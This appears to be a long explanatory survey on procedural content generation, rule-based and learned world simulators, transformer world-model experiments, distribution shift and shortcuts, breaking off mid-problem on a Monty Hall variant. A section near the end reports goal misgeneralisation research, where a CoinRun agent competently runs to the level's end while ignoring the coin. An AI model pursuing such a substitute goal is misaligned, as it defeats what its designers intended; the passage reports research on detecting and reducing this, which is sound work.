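New combinations of familiar parts can defeat a delivery robot yet bore a player, because the parts interact on the street but not in the template. A puddle may block the only ramp that an oncoming wheelchair can use, whereas swapping the town in the template doesn't change how the player deals with the monster. emshort.blog's *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (2016) gives the card game Dominion as an example where combinations do matter, since a card may be pointless alongside some cards and a major source of points alongside others. Designing parts that interact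 like this is difficult, and the article also recommends a more modest approach, letting generated text reflect what the player has done. In one of its author's own games, a robot starts talking about specific varieties of apple after the player teaches it botany.

Rabii and Cook prove a limit on what recombination can add. Let |G| be the length of a generator's code in bits and N the number of its outputs. Let K* be the Kolmogorov complexity of its most complex output, meaning the combined length of the shortest program and input that produce it. If every seed gives a different output, then

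log₂ N ≤ K* ≤ |G| + log₂ N.

The upper bound holds because the generator's code and a seed together describe any output completely. The lower bound holds because there are too few short descriptions to give each of N different outputs its own. For the quest template, log₂ N is about 21.6 bits, less than three characters of plain text. Everything else in a quest comes from the code and the lists, which all 3.2 million quests share.

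An author who wants more complex outputs can write more code or increase N, the number of possible outputs. Writing more code requires working out more about what makes a good quest. Increasing N is easy, since adding a sixth slot with twenty fillers brings the total to 64 million, but Rabii and Cook argue that this is how designers end up with "oatmeal", outputs that are all different but seem the same. They contrast this with what happened when Minecraft added villages, which the game assembles from templates for houses and farms. The number of seeds stayed the same, and the worlds probably became more complex because the designers had put more knowledge into the generator.

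The theorem does not predict whether a player will enjoy the result. A screen of random dots is extremely complex by this measure, but such screens look much alike.

Perceived variety also depends on where players look. Karth describes how the generator in Elite: Dangerous could vary the shape of space stations widely, but players missed much of the variation because the stations were roughly cylindrical and players usually approached them end-on, watching the docking port.

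Sameness is not always a fault. Compton told her audience that trees can repeat, and Karth similarly says that players need to see a forest but do not examine each trunk. Removing content can sometimes help, as *oatmeal spice* (2026) argues with a program that scatters shapes of random size and colour. This is probably because samples from the same full mixture all resemble the mixture. In the quest game, towns are interchangeable if they all draw on the same twenty monsters. Limiting each town to three monsters gives 1,140 possible sets, and players may remember one town for its wolves.

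### Daggerfall

Daggerfall, a 1996 fantasy role-playing game, was an attempt to give players an entire world of generated places. According to *Tangent*, an essay on attempts to automate the running of such games, the game had about 4,000 dungeons and 5,000 settlements across about 60,000 square miles. Its developers generated the main sites on their own computers and adjusted them by hand. The quests came from several hundred templates, and typically had the player collect something from a house or kill a certain number of monsters in a dungeon.

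The essay describes most of this world as lifeless. Between towns there was nothing to do except fight an occasional random monster, and each new town was like the last one with different shops. The generator produced many places but few new reasons to visit them. Designers could not have improved this much by hand, because spending even one hour on each of the 9,000 sites would have taken one person working full time more than four years.

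The essay compares Daggerfall with Baldur's Gate, a game of the same period whose makers wrote each character and side quest individually. Baldur's Gate was rewarding to explore, but it took about 90 person-years to make and offered perhaps 60 hours of play, or 1.5 person-years of work per hour. Both judgements come from one enthusiast writing long afterwards. Players who wanted a sense of distance may have valued Daggerfall's empty country between towns.

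### Measuring a generator's range

Developers can't inspect 10,000 generated levels one by one, but they can summarize them with Smith and Whitehead's expressive range analysis. The developers choose measures, generate a large sample, plot how many levels fall at each combination of values, and then change the generator's settings to see how the plot changes. Smith and Whitehead recommend measuring properties that the settings don't control directly, because otherwise the plot would only show what the designer had asked for.

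Two measures describe the levels Launchpad generates. Linearity is the average distance of a level's platform midpoints from a straight line fitted through them, scaled so that 0 means very straight. Leniency scores each component by how much it can hurt the player, from +1 for an enemy or a gap to −1 for a jump with nothing to fall into, so a higher score means a less forgiving level.

The plot of 10,000 levels showed a clear bias towards straight ones, which Smith and Whitehead traced to a detail they had considered minor. Their early levels had lacked any recognisable pattern, so they had made the program slightly more likely to repeat components it had already used. Upward jumps then tended to follow upward jumps, which lined the platforms up along a slope. They write that they would never have noticed the bias without the analysis.

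A plot shows gaps only in the properties on its axes. Launchpad cannot make a level in which the player chooses between paths or turns back, but the plot doesn't show this limit because neither axis measures it. Smith and Whitehead knew about the limit from the design of their algorithm. Leniency also ignores order, so a level with five enemies at the start scores the same as one that spreads them out. For this reason, they declined to call it a measure of difficulty.

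Later researchers have questioned the choice of axes. In *The Right Variety*, Withington and Tokarchuk (2023) knew of no method for justifying the choice of one pair of measures over another. They found that researchers had relied on custom or intuition, or had plotted every pair. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) adds that two-dimensional plots prevent deeper analysis of how several measures interact.

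Hervé and colleagues write that studies of common measures found few correlations with the experience players reported, all of them weak. In one case, researchers applied a measure of disorder to Minecraft maps before and after a program had built a settlement. The untouched terrain largely determined the result, while players responded mostly to the few new houses. Hervé and colleagues propose that programs should first identify the parts that stand out to a player, such as a tower on the horizon, and evaluate those, but they have not yet shown that the resulting scores agree with players' judgements. Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis, in *Evaluating content generators*, treat questionnaires as a second method alongside the plots.

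### Generators that learn from examples

A learned generator takes its parts, and the ways of combining them, from examples. A simple version cuts existing levels into columns of tiles and counts how often each column follows another. It then builds a new level by choosing each column at random, weighted by how often it followed the previous one in the examples. Nobody has to write a rule that pipes stand on the ground, because the examples contain no floating pipes. Neural networks can also learn patterns that extend over larger areas.

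With a learned system, the author doesn't have to put such regularities into words, but somebody still chooses the examples. Karth mentions Deep Dream, a 2015 image program whose pictures contained dogs conspicuously often because its training photographs included a disproportionate number of dog breeds.

In principle, a large model is much less restricted than a quest template. Its parameters count towards |G|, so Rabii and Cook's upper bound is too high to matter in practice. Sampling imposes a tighter limit, because a model given little guidance mostly produces what was typical of its training data. Kreminski (2025) illustrates this with an image model and the prompt "cat pirate". Four outputs reflected almost nothing except the model's stereotype of a cat pirate, while more precise prompts gave distinct versions. These few pictures are an illustration and not an experiment, but if the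 same holds for levels and quests, much of the variety will again depend on what a person writes, this time in the prompt.

Unlike templates, language models respond to whatever the player types. AI Dungeon, an early example, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that the game's developer had trained further on transcripts of text adventures. *Tangent* describes a player entering a guild hall in the game, leaving for another building and going back, after which the game described the hall as a place the character had only seen from a distance. The game also accepted commands that made no sense in its fantasy setting, such as flying to Tahiti. GPT-2 could use only a few hundred words of earlier text. Current models can use far more, so these examples are weak evidence about how often current models contradict themselves.

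Expressive range plots cannot show whether players perceive more variety in learned content than in authored content while the plotted measures correlate so weakly with player experience. To test this directly, researchers could give players a long series of levels from each kind of generator, without telling them which was which, and record when they stopped noticing anything new. Without such a test, a wider spread on a plot is evidence only that the levels differ more in the properties researchers chose to measure.

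## Simulated worlds, built from rules or learned from data

Unlike a level generator, which usually finishes before the player arrives, a simulation must show what happens after each action. Programmers can write rules that update a stored description of the world, called its state, or they can train a model on recordings to predict what comes next. Both methods depend on a world model, which is any representation that predicts how an environment changes after an action, but people can read it directly only when it consists of written rules.

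### Many small rules and one shared state

Suppose a game stores what lies on every square of a map, along with the position, hunger and health of every animal. The program applies its rules several times a second. One rule moves a hungry animal towards food, and another reduces the health of an animal that has eaten poison. Two rules interact whenever one changes stored information that the other uses, even if the programmers never considered the two together.

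A simulation with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs of rules and 161,700 groups of three. A tester who spent one minute on each pair would need about 83 hours. The groups of three would take almost 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The rules in most groups do not interact, but the designer can't be sure in advance which ones do.

In December 2015, cats began dying in Dwarf Fortress, a game that simulates a colony of dwarves in great detail. In *Cats dying for no reason*, the player FortunaDraken (2015) reported two dead cats covered in vomit, with no record of a fight. The player had confined one of them to a food store with no drinks.

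The game's designer, Tarn Adams, explains the cause in PC Gamer's *How cats get drunk in Dwarf Fortress*. He had just added taverns, where dwarves sometimes spill their mugs. Code he had written about eight years earlier to make characters leave bloody footprints made any liquid stick to the feet of whoever walked through it. Another rule made cats lick themselves clean and swallow what they licked off. The rule for drunkenness accounted for body size, but the licking rule always delivered a full dose, so a cat that cleaned its paws swallowed a whole mug of beer.

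Players worked out most of this within four days. One guessed that the cats were licking up spilled drink, and another found the instruction to swallow in the data for the cats' cleaning action. Adams then reduced the effect of anything swallowed while cleaning. According to the exchange under FortunaDraken's report, Adams kept the case open until players had tested the new version because he was not sure he had found the only cause.

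Ultima Online, an online role-playing game launched in 1997, was harder to repair. In *UO's resource system, part 2*, Koster describes the original rules for its animals. Every object contained resources such as meat, fur or wood, and every animal had a list of what it ate. A hungry animal searched its surroundings for something on the list. Its "bite" determined how large an animal it would attack. Wolves in a pack added their bites together, so a pack would attack a deer that a lone wolf would ignore. If players killed the rabbits, the wolves would turn to deer, and a dragon that found no deer might wander into a village and attack it, without the developers having to script the attack.

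In Ultima Online, new animals drew their meat and fur from a "resource bank" with a fixed total. Simpson (1999), in *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online*, explains that the fixed total was meant to prevent the inflation seen in earlier online worlds. If a sheep's wool was made into a shirt, the wool would return to the bank for another sheep when the shirt wore out. But characters improved at tailoring by practising it, so players made far more shirts than anyone wanted, and kept them. One character had over ten thousand identical shirts in his house. The bank ran out of wool, and the game could not produce more sheep.

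The total of a resource R was divided between the bank B, the animals and objects in circulation C, and the players' hoards H:

B + C + H = R.

If R is fixed and H keeps growing, B and C must shrink. Suppose players store 100 more units of wool each day than they release. A world with 10,000 units has none left for sheep after 100 days, and doubling the total only postpones this to day 200. The designers tried adding resources, but Simpson reports that these also ended up in storage. Making objects decay faster would have helped, but players strongly resisted rules that took away their possessions. The designers eventually cut the loop, so that worn-out objects disappeared and new resources entered the world at a roughly constant rate. This ended the shortage, but the hoards kept growing and burdening the servers.

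A popular account, GameTyrant's *ULTIMA ONLINE Spent 3 Years Developing A System That Was Destroyed*, blames the players more directly. It quotes the game's creator, Richard Garriott, as saying that people killed every animal as soon as it appeared. In *Did players destroy the UO ecology?*, Koster, the original lead designer, disputes this and attributes the collapse to hoarding. He says the team switched off the animals' food-seeking behaviour separately, because of the computing power needed for all the searching and route-finding. To save computing power, the team had already made animals inactive when no player was nearby, which by itself ruined the large-scale ecology. He also thinks that if the bank had supplied more animals, they would have starved. These are participants' recollections, and they don't establish whether the feeding rules could ever have produced a stable ecology.

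The game's early test version also let animals grow stronger by fighting, as players' characters did, with unexpected results. Rabbits that escaped attackers became dangerous, and Koster recalls watching them wipe out packs of wolves and new players who took them for easy prey. The developers changed the rule but left one monster rabbit in the finished game, according to GameBanshee's *Ultima Online GDC Online Retrospective*.

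Some repairs have to change players' incentives. Ultima Online's automated vendors at first charged a fee based on the raw materials in their stock. Because nobody could rob the vendors, players used them as safe storage, setting absurdly high prices so that nothing would sell. The designers then based the fee on the asking price, and Simpson reports that the practice fell sharply.

In each of these cases, people could trace the surprise to particular rules and change them. But a rule-built world can compute the consequences only of actions that its designers provided, even if some of those consequences surprise them. Ultima Online's players could not invent a new way to manufacture something. Adventure, a text game from the mid-1970s, accepts "drink water" but not "climb tree", even though it opens beside a forest, as *Tangent* notes.

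### Worlds that a model predicts

A learned simulator has no list of permitted actions. At step t it receives the observations so far, o₁ to oₜ, and the user's actions, a₁ to aₜ. It computes a probability for each possible next observation:

P(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ).

The program draws one of these at random, shows it to the user and adds it to the history. In a text game, an observation is a passage of prose and an action is whatever the player types. The model can continue any sentence, so AI Dungeon, released in 2019, accepted the flight to Tahiti. The game kept no separate record of its world to check the destination against.

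Google DeepMind's Genie 3 applies the same principle to video. The observations are frames, the actions are the user's controls, and the model generates each new view of a place as the user moves through it.

Purely predictive simulators also lose objects because they keep no separate record of the world's state. Suppose a user puts a red mug on a kitchen table and goes for a walk. A rule-built game stores the mug's position until a rule changes it, but a predictive simulator has only the frames that showed the mug. If the model can use its last 1,440 frames and runs at 24 frames per second, it loses those frames a minute after the mug leaves view. If the user then returns, the model draws a plausible kitchen table, which may have no mug on it.

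A longer history postpones this, but the model must also use that history correctly, and the history comes to include the model's own mistakes. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a lasting error, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Engineers can reduce the problem by adding noise to the training histories, so that the model learns to predict well from slightly wrong input. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used this method in *From Kepler to Newton* for simulated planets, whose predicted positions otherwise drifted further from the true ones over time.

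Measuring how well such a model represents a world is hard without a complete description of that world to compare it with. Researchers have therefore studied smaller worlds with known rules, including the streets of Manhattan.

### The taxi-route experiment

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions such as "north" or "south-west", followed by an end marker. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next item in each route without ever showing them the map.

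The researchers prepared three sets of training routes. The first contained shortest paths, and the second contained shortest paths computed after slightly varying the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks, which wander through the city before reaching the destination. For start and destination pairs absent from training, the models produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

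These scores don't prove that a model has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. When most moves are legal, making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned how the simulated world works.

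Their own tests check longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The compression score measures how consistently a model accepts the same continuations after both routes. If two routes lead to different places, some continuations are legal after only one of them, and distinction recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after only that route. A model with a perfect map would score 1 on both measures.

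The researchers also forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, while making sure the destination remained reachable.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of detour per turn | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
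| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

Routes in the shortest-path training set averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn, a route of that length has about a 32% chance of at least one detour. The model failed on 34% of routes, so a single detour was probably enough to make it fail on most of the routes where one occurred.

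Shortest paths contain no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn, so a detour puts a model trained on them outside its training distribution, even though every street appears in its training data. Random walks contain many such examples, and the model trained on them handled detours far better.

Finally, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their program added a false street only when a generated route could not be drawn with real ones. The resulting map had flyovers crossing other streets and streets running in directions that contradicted their labels. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added errors at random to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's, and drew the map again. This second map looked much more like Manhattan. The model's errors were evidently not random, and the researchers concluded that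 its internal map was incoherent.

### What the models had learned

The same group later tested a model of planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained the orbits by a force that depends on mass and distance, and this force also applies to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

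The researchers then trained the model further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. It predicted the forces poorly, although a model that already represented orbits in Newton's terms should need few examples. When they searched for formulas that matched its predictions, they found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including a formula with a single mass and no distance.

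A similar test used the board game Othello. Models that nearly always chose legal moves were trained to reproduce the board, and they often got it wrong. Yet the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. Vafa and colleagues infer that the models group positions by which moves are legal next. This is enough to predict legal moves, but not to answer a new question such as which player has more pieces.

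Liu and colleagues reply that the planetary result came from avoidable design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and began with an unrelated random code for each, so it had to learn from data which intervals were adjacent. It learned this only roughly, and a model must represent positions accurately to compute a force that depends on distance. A transformer that used plain numbers as coordinates and was trained on histories with added noise learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also limited it to the most recent positions, its internal representations contained Newtonian forces.

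The limit worked because two recent positions, close together in time, determine where a planet goes next. With a longer history, the model can also predict the next position by fitting a curve through old ones. The same limit would be harmful in the kitchen, since the last two frames may not show the table. A short memory helps when everything relevant is visible, so the right design depends on knowledge of the world being modeled. Liu and colleagues had that knowledge because they were trying to recover a law physicists already knew.

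*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes training the taxi models to also predict their own next internal state, which raised the compression score to 0.71. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a much smaller benefit when they compared two models of equal size. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.56, and success under detours rose from 77.5% to 78.5%.

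Beckmann and colleagues directly challenge the conclusion that the model's map is incoherent. They examined the internal activity of the large random-walk model and found a distinct pattern for almost every intersection. From these patterns they could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. To check that the model used the patterns, they replaced the one for the taxi's true position with that of another intersection next to the destination. In 200 cases, the model chose the right turn for the substituted position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted the pattern of a random intersection. In a separate test, they recovered the correct next intersection for 89% of legal moves.

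The model made illegal turns because its patterns for different intersections overlap. It has only 1,600 numbers to represent more than 4,500 intersections. On average, when one intersection's pattern is at full strength, the pattern most similar to it also registers at about two-thirds strength. This usually does no harm, partly because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so a turn chosen for the wrong intersection is often still legal. But the signal for the true position becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the researchers' test. In these situations, another intersection's pattern can dominate, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at that intersection.

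The finding applies only to the random-walk model, one of the three original models. In the models trained on the two kinds of shortest path, Beckmann and colleagues could read the position with 90% accuracy at only 13% and 17% of intersections, and almost no routes survived their detour test. The original conclusion stands for those models but was too strong for the random-walk model, because one cannot tell from a model's route errors whether its map is wrong or it has lost its place on a good map. These two faults need different repairs.

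### Keeping the facts outside the model

One such repair is to have ordinary software keep track of the facts. Beckmann and colleagues tried a version of this by adding the pattern for the correct intersection to the model's internal activity after every move. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3% in the test without detours, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detour routes still failed. The model also had to choose a way to the destination, and correct information about its position did not guarantee a good choice.

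A conventional navigation program avoids both problems by storing the map and searching it for a route. After a detour, it searches again from the new position. But it works only where somebody has mapped the streets, and it can handle only requests its designers anticipated. Hybrid systems are meant to combine stored facts with a learned model's ability to handle unexpected requests.

In a hybrid text game, the program might store that a lamp is in the hall and the player is in the kitchen. When the player types "grab the light", a language model translates this into a proposed change, moving the lamp from the hall to the player's bag. The program checks the proposal against its rules and rejects it because the player is in another room. The model then receives the unchanged state and tells the player that there is no lamp in the kitchen. An hour later, the lamp is still in the hall, even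 if the model can no longer read the earlier conversation.

The arrangement protects only facts that the program represents. Suppose the player paints the lamp blue and the state has no entry for colour. The program can reject the action, as Adventure rejected attempts to climb trees. It can also let the model add "blue" as a new entry, which keeps the description consistent but has no other effect, since no rule reads it. A guard who is supposed to look for a blue lamp will not react unless the model mentions the colour and proposes a suitable reaction. Some agents go further and write new rules as code when they meet an unknown game, but the rules they guess may be wrong.

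The narration can also fail to match the state. Rule-based games have had this problem without any language model. In Ultima Online, the trees on the screen were part of a fixed background and could not store wood, so the programmers put one invisible object in each small area of the map to hold the wood for all the trees there. Koster recalls that a player could take a large amount of wood from one tree and find the neighbouring trees exhausted too. A language model that describes five healthy trees when the state holds no wood confuses players in the same way, and the program cannot detect the mismatch unless it checks the prose as well as the proposed changes.

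Simulated towns can similarly use a language model to generate what characters say and plan, while ordinary software keeps the map, the time of day and a log of what each character has seen and done. The log soon becomes too long to give to the model in full, so the program selects the entries that seem relevant before prompting the model for the character's next action. If the program leaves out an invitation, the character misses the party, even though the invitation is still in the log. If it stores a shop's location but not its opening hours, a character may go there when it is closed.

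Observers might find either character believable, because people also forget invitations and misjudge opening hours. Believability ratings therefore cannot replace a comparison with the stored facts, and that comparison covers only the facts that somebody stored. The same limit applies when a language model acts as game master for human players, because they can ask about anything in the room, including details nobody stored.

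## How learned models respond to inputs unlike their training data

The transformers were all trained to generate taxi routes through the same city, but only the one trained on random walks handled detours well. The models behaved differently because the training program fitted each one to different examples.

A learned model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which usually start at random values. The fitting program computes the average loss over the training examples, calculates which small change to each parameter would lower it, makes those changes and repeats, often millions of times. No step uses inputs outside the training examples.

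A formula with two parameters shows the consequence:

h(x) = a·x + c·x(x − 1).

Suppose a program fits the model ax + cx(x − 1) to two training examples, x = 0 with the answer 0 and x = 1 with the answer 1. The program soon arrives at a = 1. But x(x − 1) is 0 in both examples, so c has no effect on the loss and keeps its random starting value. For x = 3, the fitted model predicts 3 + 6c, which is 6 if c started at 0.5 and 0 if it started at −0.5, even though both versions fit the training examples perfectly.

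### Many models with the same test score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of its examples is an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference, but not β and D separately.

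For example, a transmission rate β of 0.4 per day with an infectious period D of 5 days gives the same early growth rate as β = 0.25 with D = 20. Both give 0.2 per day, so cases double every three and a half days. But in the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, the height of the peak depends on the product βD. About 15% of the population has the disease at the peak if people stay infectious for five days, compared with about 48% if they stay infectious for twenty. A study of how long patients stay infectious could distinguish between the two pairs of values, but collecting more early case counts would not help.

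D'Amour and colleagues trained a neural network image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The resulting models labelled an average of 75.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little or no indication of its accuracy on damaged ones. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed more from each other on pictures from a type of camera absent from their training data than on pictures from familiar types.

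These differences are small compared with the drop that all 50 copies shared, from about 76% to about 20%, so the random seed explains little of the failure. Most of the drop must come from what the copies had in common, such as their photographs, design and fitting program. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative because changing the seed produces only some of the models a procedure could return.

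A learner's inductive bias is its preference among functions that fit the training data equally well. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) measures this bias with a method from cognitive psychology. The learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple circle labelled "fep", and is then asked to name a green circle. The answer shows whether the learner favours colour or shape. In another version, the learner also sees a purple diamond labelled "fep". Diamonds now have both labels, so a learner that looks for a simple rule concludes that only colour matters and answers "dax", as people typically do. A learner that goes by overall similarity stays undecided, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep.

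Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks favoured some features over others and tended to judge new inputs by their resemblance to training examples. Relying on resemblance is a disadvantage when familiar parts occur in a new combination, like the puddle, blocked ramp and wheelchair at one corner. It can help with exceptions such as penguins, which a learner with one simple rule for all birds would expect to fly.

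### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere people will use the model. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Sara Beery mentions an algorithm that was more likely to call a tumour malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had measured the tumours they already suspected were malignant.

Suppose half the moles in a set of clinic photographs are malignant. Classifying them by shape is right 80% of the time, and classifying them as malignant whenever a ruler is present, and benign otherwise, is right 95% of the time. A model that relies on the ruler scores 95% on held-out photographs from the same clinics. If patients then photograph similar moles at home, without rulers, this model calls every mole benign and is right 50% of the time. A model that relies on shape scores 80% in both places, but developers who compare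 the two models on clinic photographs will choose the one that relies on the ruler.

Using both features does not help, because the ruler favours its answer by 19 to 1 and shape by only 4 to 1. If the two features err independently, the most accurate model for the clinic follows the ruler whenever they disagree, and adding more clinic photographs would not change this. Adding home photographs does help if they are correctly labelled. Once they make up more than a fifth of the training set, the absence of a ruler favours "benign" by less than 4 to 1, so the most accurate model judges by shape whenever there is no ruler.

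D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from underspecification. In the clinic photographs, the shortcut improves the score, so every well-fitted model will use it. If the ruler predicted the correct label only 80% of the time, the data would favour neither feature, and the random seed might determine which one a model relied on.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on where people use the model. Beery describes X-ray models that recognised which hospital had taken an image and adjusted their predictions to that hospital's disease rates. That adjustment is useful in the same hospitals as long as the rates stay the same, but misleading in a new one.

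### Changes in inputs, class frequencies and right answers

Sometimes the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. The error rate then depends on how often the new inputs are of a kind the model handles badly, and it can even go down. In Beery's work on identifying animals in pictures from fixed cameras, most of the raccoons in the training pictures appear at night. The model does much worse on raccoons in daylight, although its training data included some. It could therefore score better on pictures from a new camera that photographed raccoons only at night than it did in testing.

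In other cases, the classes look the same as before but occur with different frequencies. Let π_k be the share of class k and e_k the model's error on that class. The total error is

R = Σ π_k e_k.

If a model mislabels 20% of foxes and 2% of deer, its overall error rate is 11% where the two are equally common and 18.2% where 90% of the animals are foxes. As long as each species looks the same as before, the overall rate cannot exceed 20%, the error rate for foxes.

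Engineers can also correct for new frequencies without retraining, using a method that Beery describes. They multiply each predicted probability by the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of foxes and deer gives a picture a 70% probability of showing a deer and a 30% probability of showing a fox. If nine in ten animals are now foxes and the rest are deer, the corrected probability of a fox is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.14), or 79%. The correction requires knowing or estimating the new frequencies.

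A change in the right answers is harder to detect. Suppose the delivery robot has a model that classifies ramps as permitted or forbidden with an error of 2%, and the city then reverses the status of a tenth of them. If the model's errors are spread evenly, its new error is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 11.6%.

The ramps look the same as before, so no quantity of new pictures can reveal the change unless somebody also supplies the new answers.

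Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. In a benchmark that Beery helped build, a species recognition score fell by about 16% when researchers moved from familiar cameras to new ones. The new cameras had different backgrounds and angles, some took infrared pictures at night, and each site had its own mix of species.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can keep its skills outside the training distribution but use them for the wrong purpose, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. "Goal" here describes behaviour, in that the agent acts as if it were trying to reach something. The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and a program adjusts the agent's parameters to make actions that lead to reward more likely.

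Langosco and colleagues ran their main experiment in CoinRun, a running-and-jumping game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. Nothing else gives points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random, reachable place. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

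The agent remained competent because the obstacles varied during training, so it could score well only by learning to deal with obstacles in general. The coin, however, was always at the end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward in every training level. The designers had specified the reward correctly, since only the coin gave points, but this was not enough to determine what the agent learned to do.

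To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

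In a related maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which the training left unspecified. The CoinRun result is less ambiguous because the coin was still in the test levels and differed only in its position.

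More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level also collected coins placed anywhere else.

How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the game. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a little variety may not be enough. Suppose each level gives a score between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and its substitute call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most α from its average score. If α is 1%, it loses at most 0.01, and training may end before it corrects such a small loss.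 In their experiments with a simulated mouse in a maze, ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour when α was below about 10% in two games and below about 1% in a third.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train more often on levels with high regret, where the agent's score falls far short of the best possible score. If the mouse runs to an empty corner while the cheese lies elsewhere, regret is high, so the program selects that level and similar ones again. The best version worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals, but it used a separate program to calculate the best possible score for each level. When the researchers instead estimated that score from the agent's own past attempts, one version did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. The method also assumes that the simulator can produce levels that distinguish the goals and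 that the reward is correct in them.

### General procedures or wide coverage in language models

It is hard to tell which problems are unlike a large language model's training data, because the data include so much public text that even an unusual-looking problem may closely resemble something in them. When a model solves such a problem, some researchers take this as evidence that it has learned a general procedure that also works on problems not in its training data. Others attribute the success to coverage, meaning that the model adapted an answer from something similar in the data. The first view has support because no data set can contain every possible problem, and the second because people who write test problems often adapt old ones.

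Experimenters can test whether a model has learned a general procedure or memorised answers by altering familiar problems. They can reword a problem without changing its structure, in which case a general procedure should still work. They can also change the structure while keeping much of the wording, which makes a memorised answer wrong.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) used both kinds of alteration in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* They tested eight language models on probability problems, each model with and without chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The average score was 0.96 on 50 standard textbook exercises and 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems. The best configuration on the counterintuitive problems, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 0.84. Many people also get counterintuitive problems wrong, so this gap alone does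 not show that the models lack a general procedure.

The models did almost perfectly on all but one of the well-known paradoxes, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average on versions with the same structure and a different story.

Avena and colleagues also altered the structure of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, one of three doors hides a car and the others hide goats. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where everything is, opens another that hides a goat. Switching to the remaining door then wins the car two times out of three. In the altered version, sheep replace the goats, and the player wants the "golden" sheep, which the host cannot tell from the ordinary ones. The host opens a door and reveals an ordinary sheep.

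The player should now keep the original door. If the player has picked the golden sheep, which has a probability of 1/3, the host must reveal the ordinary one. If the player has picked the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, which gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the player has picked the ordinary sheep, the host can reveal only the golden one, which did not happen. The original door therefore hides the golden sheep with probability

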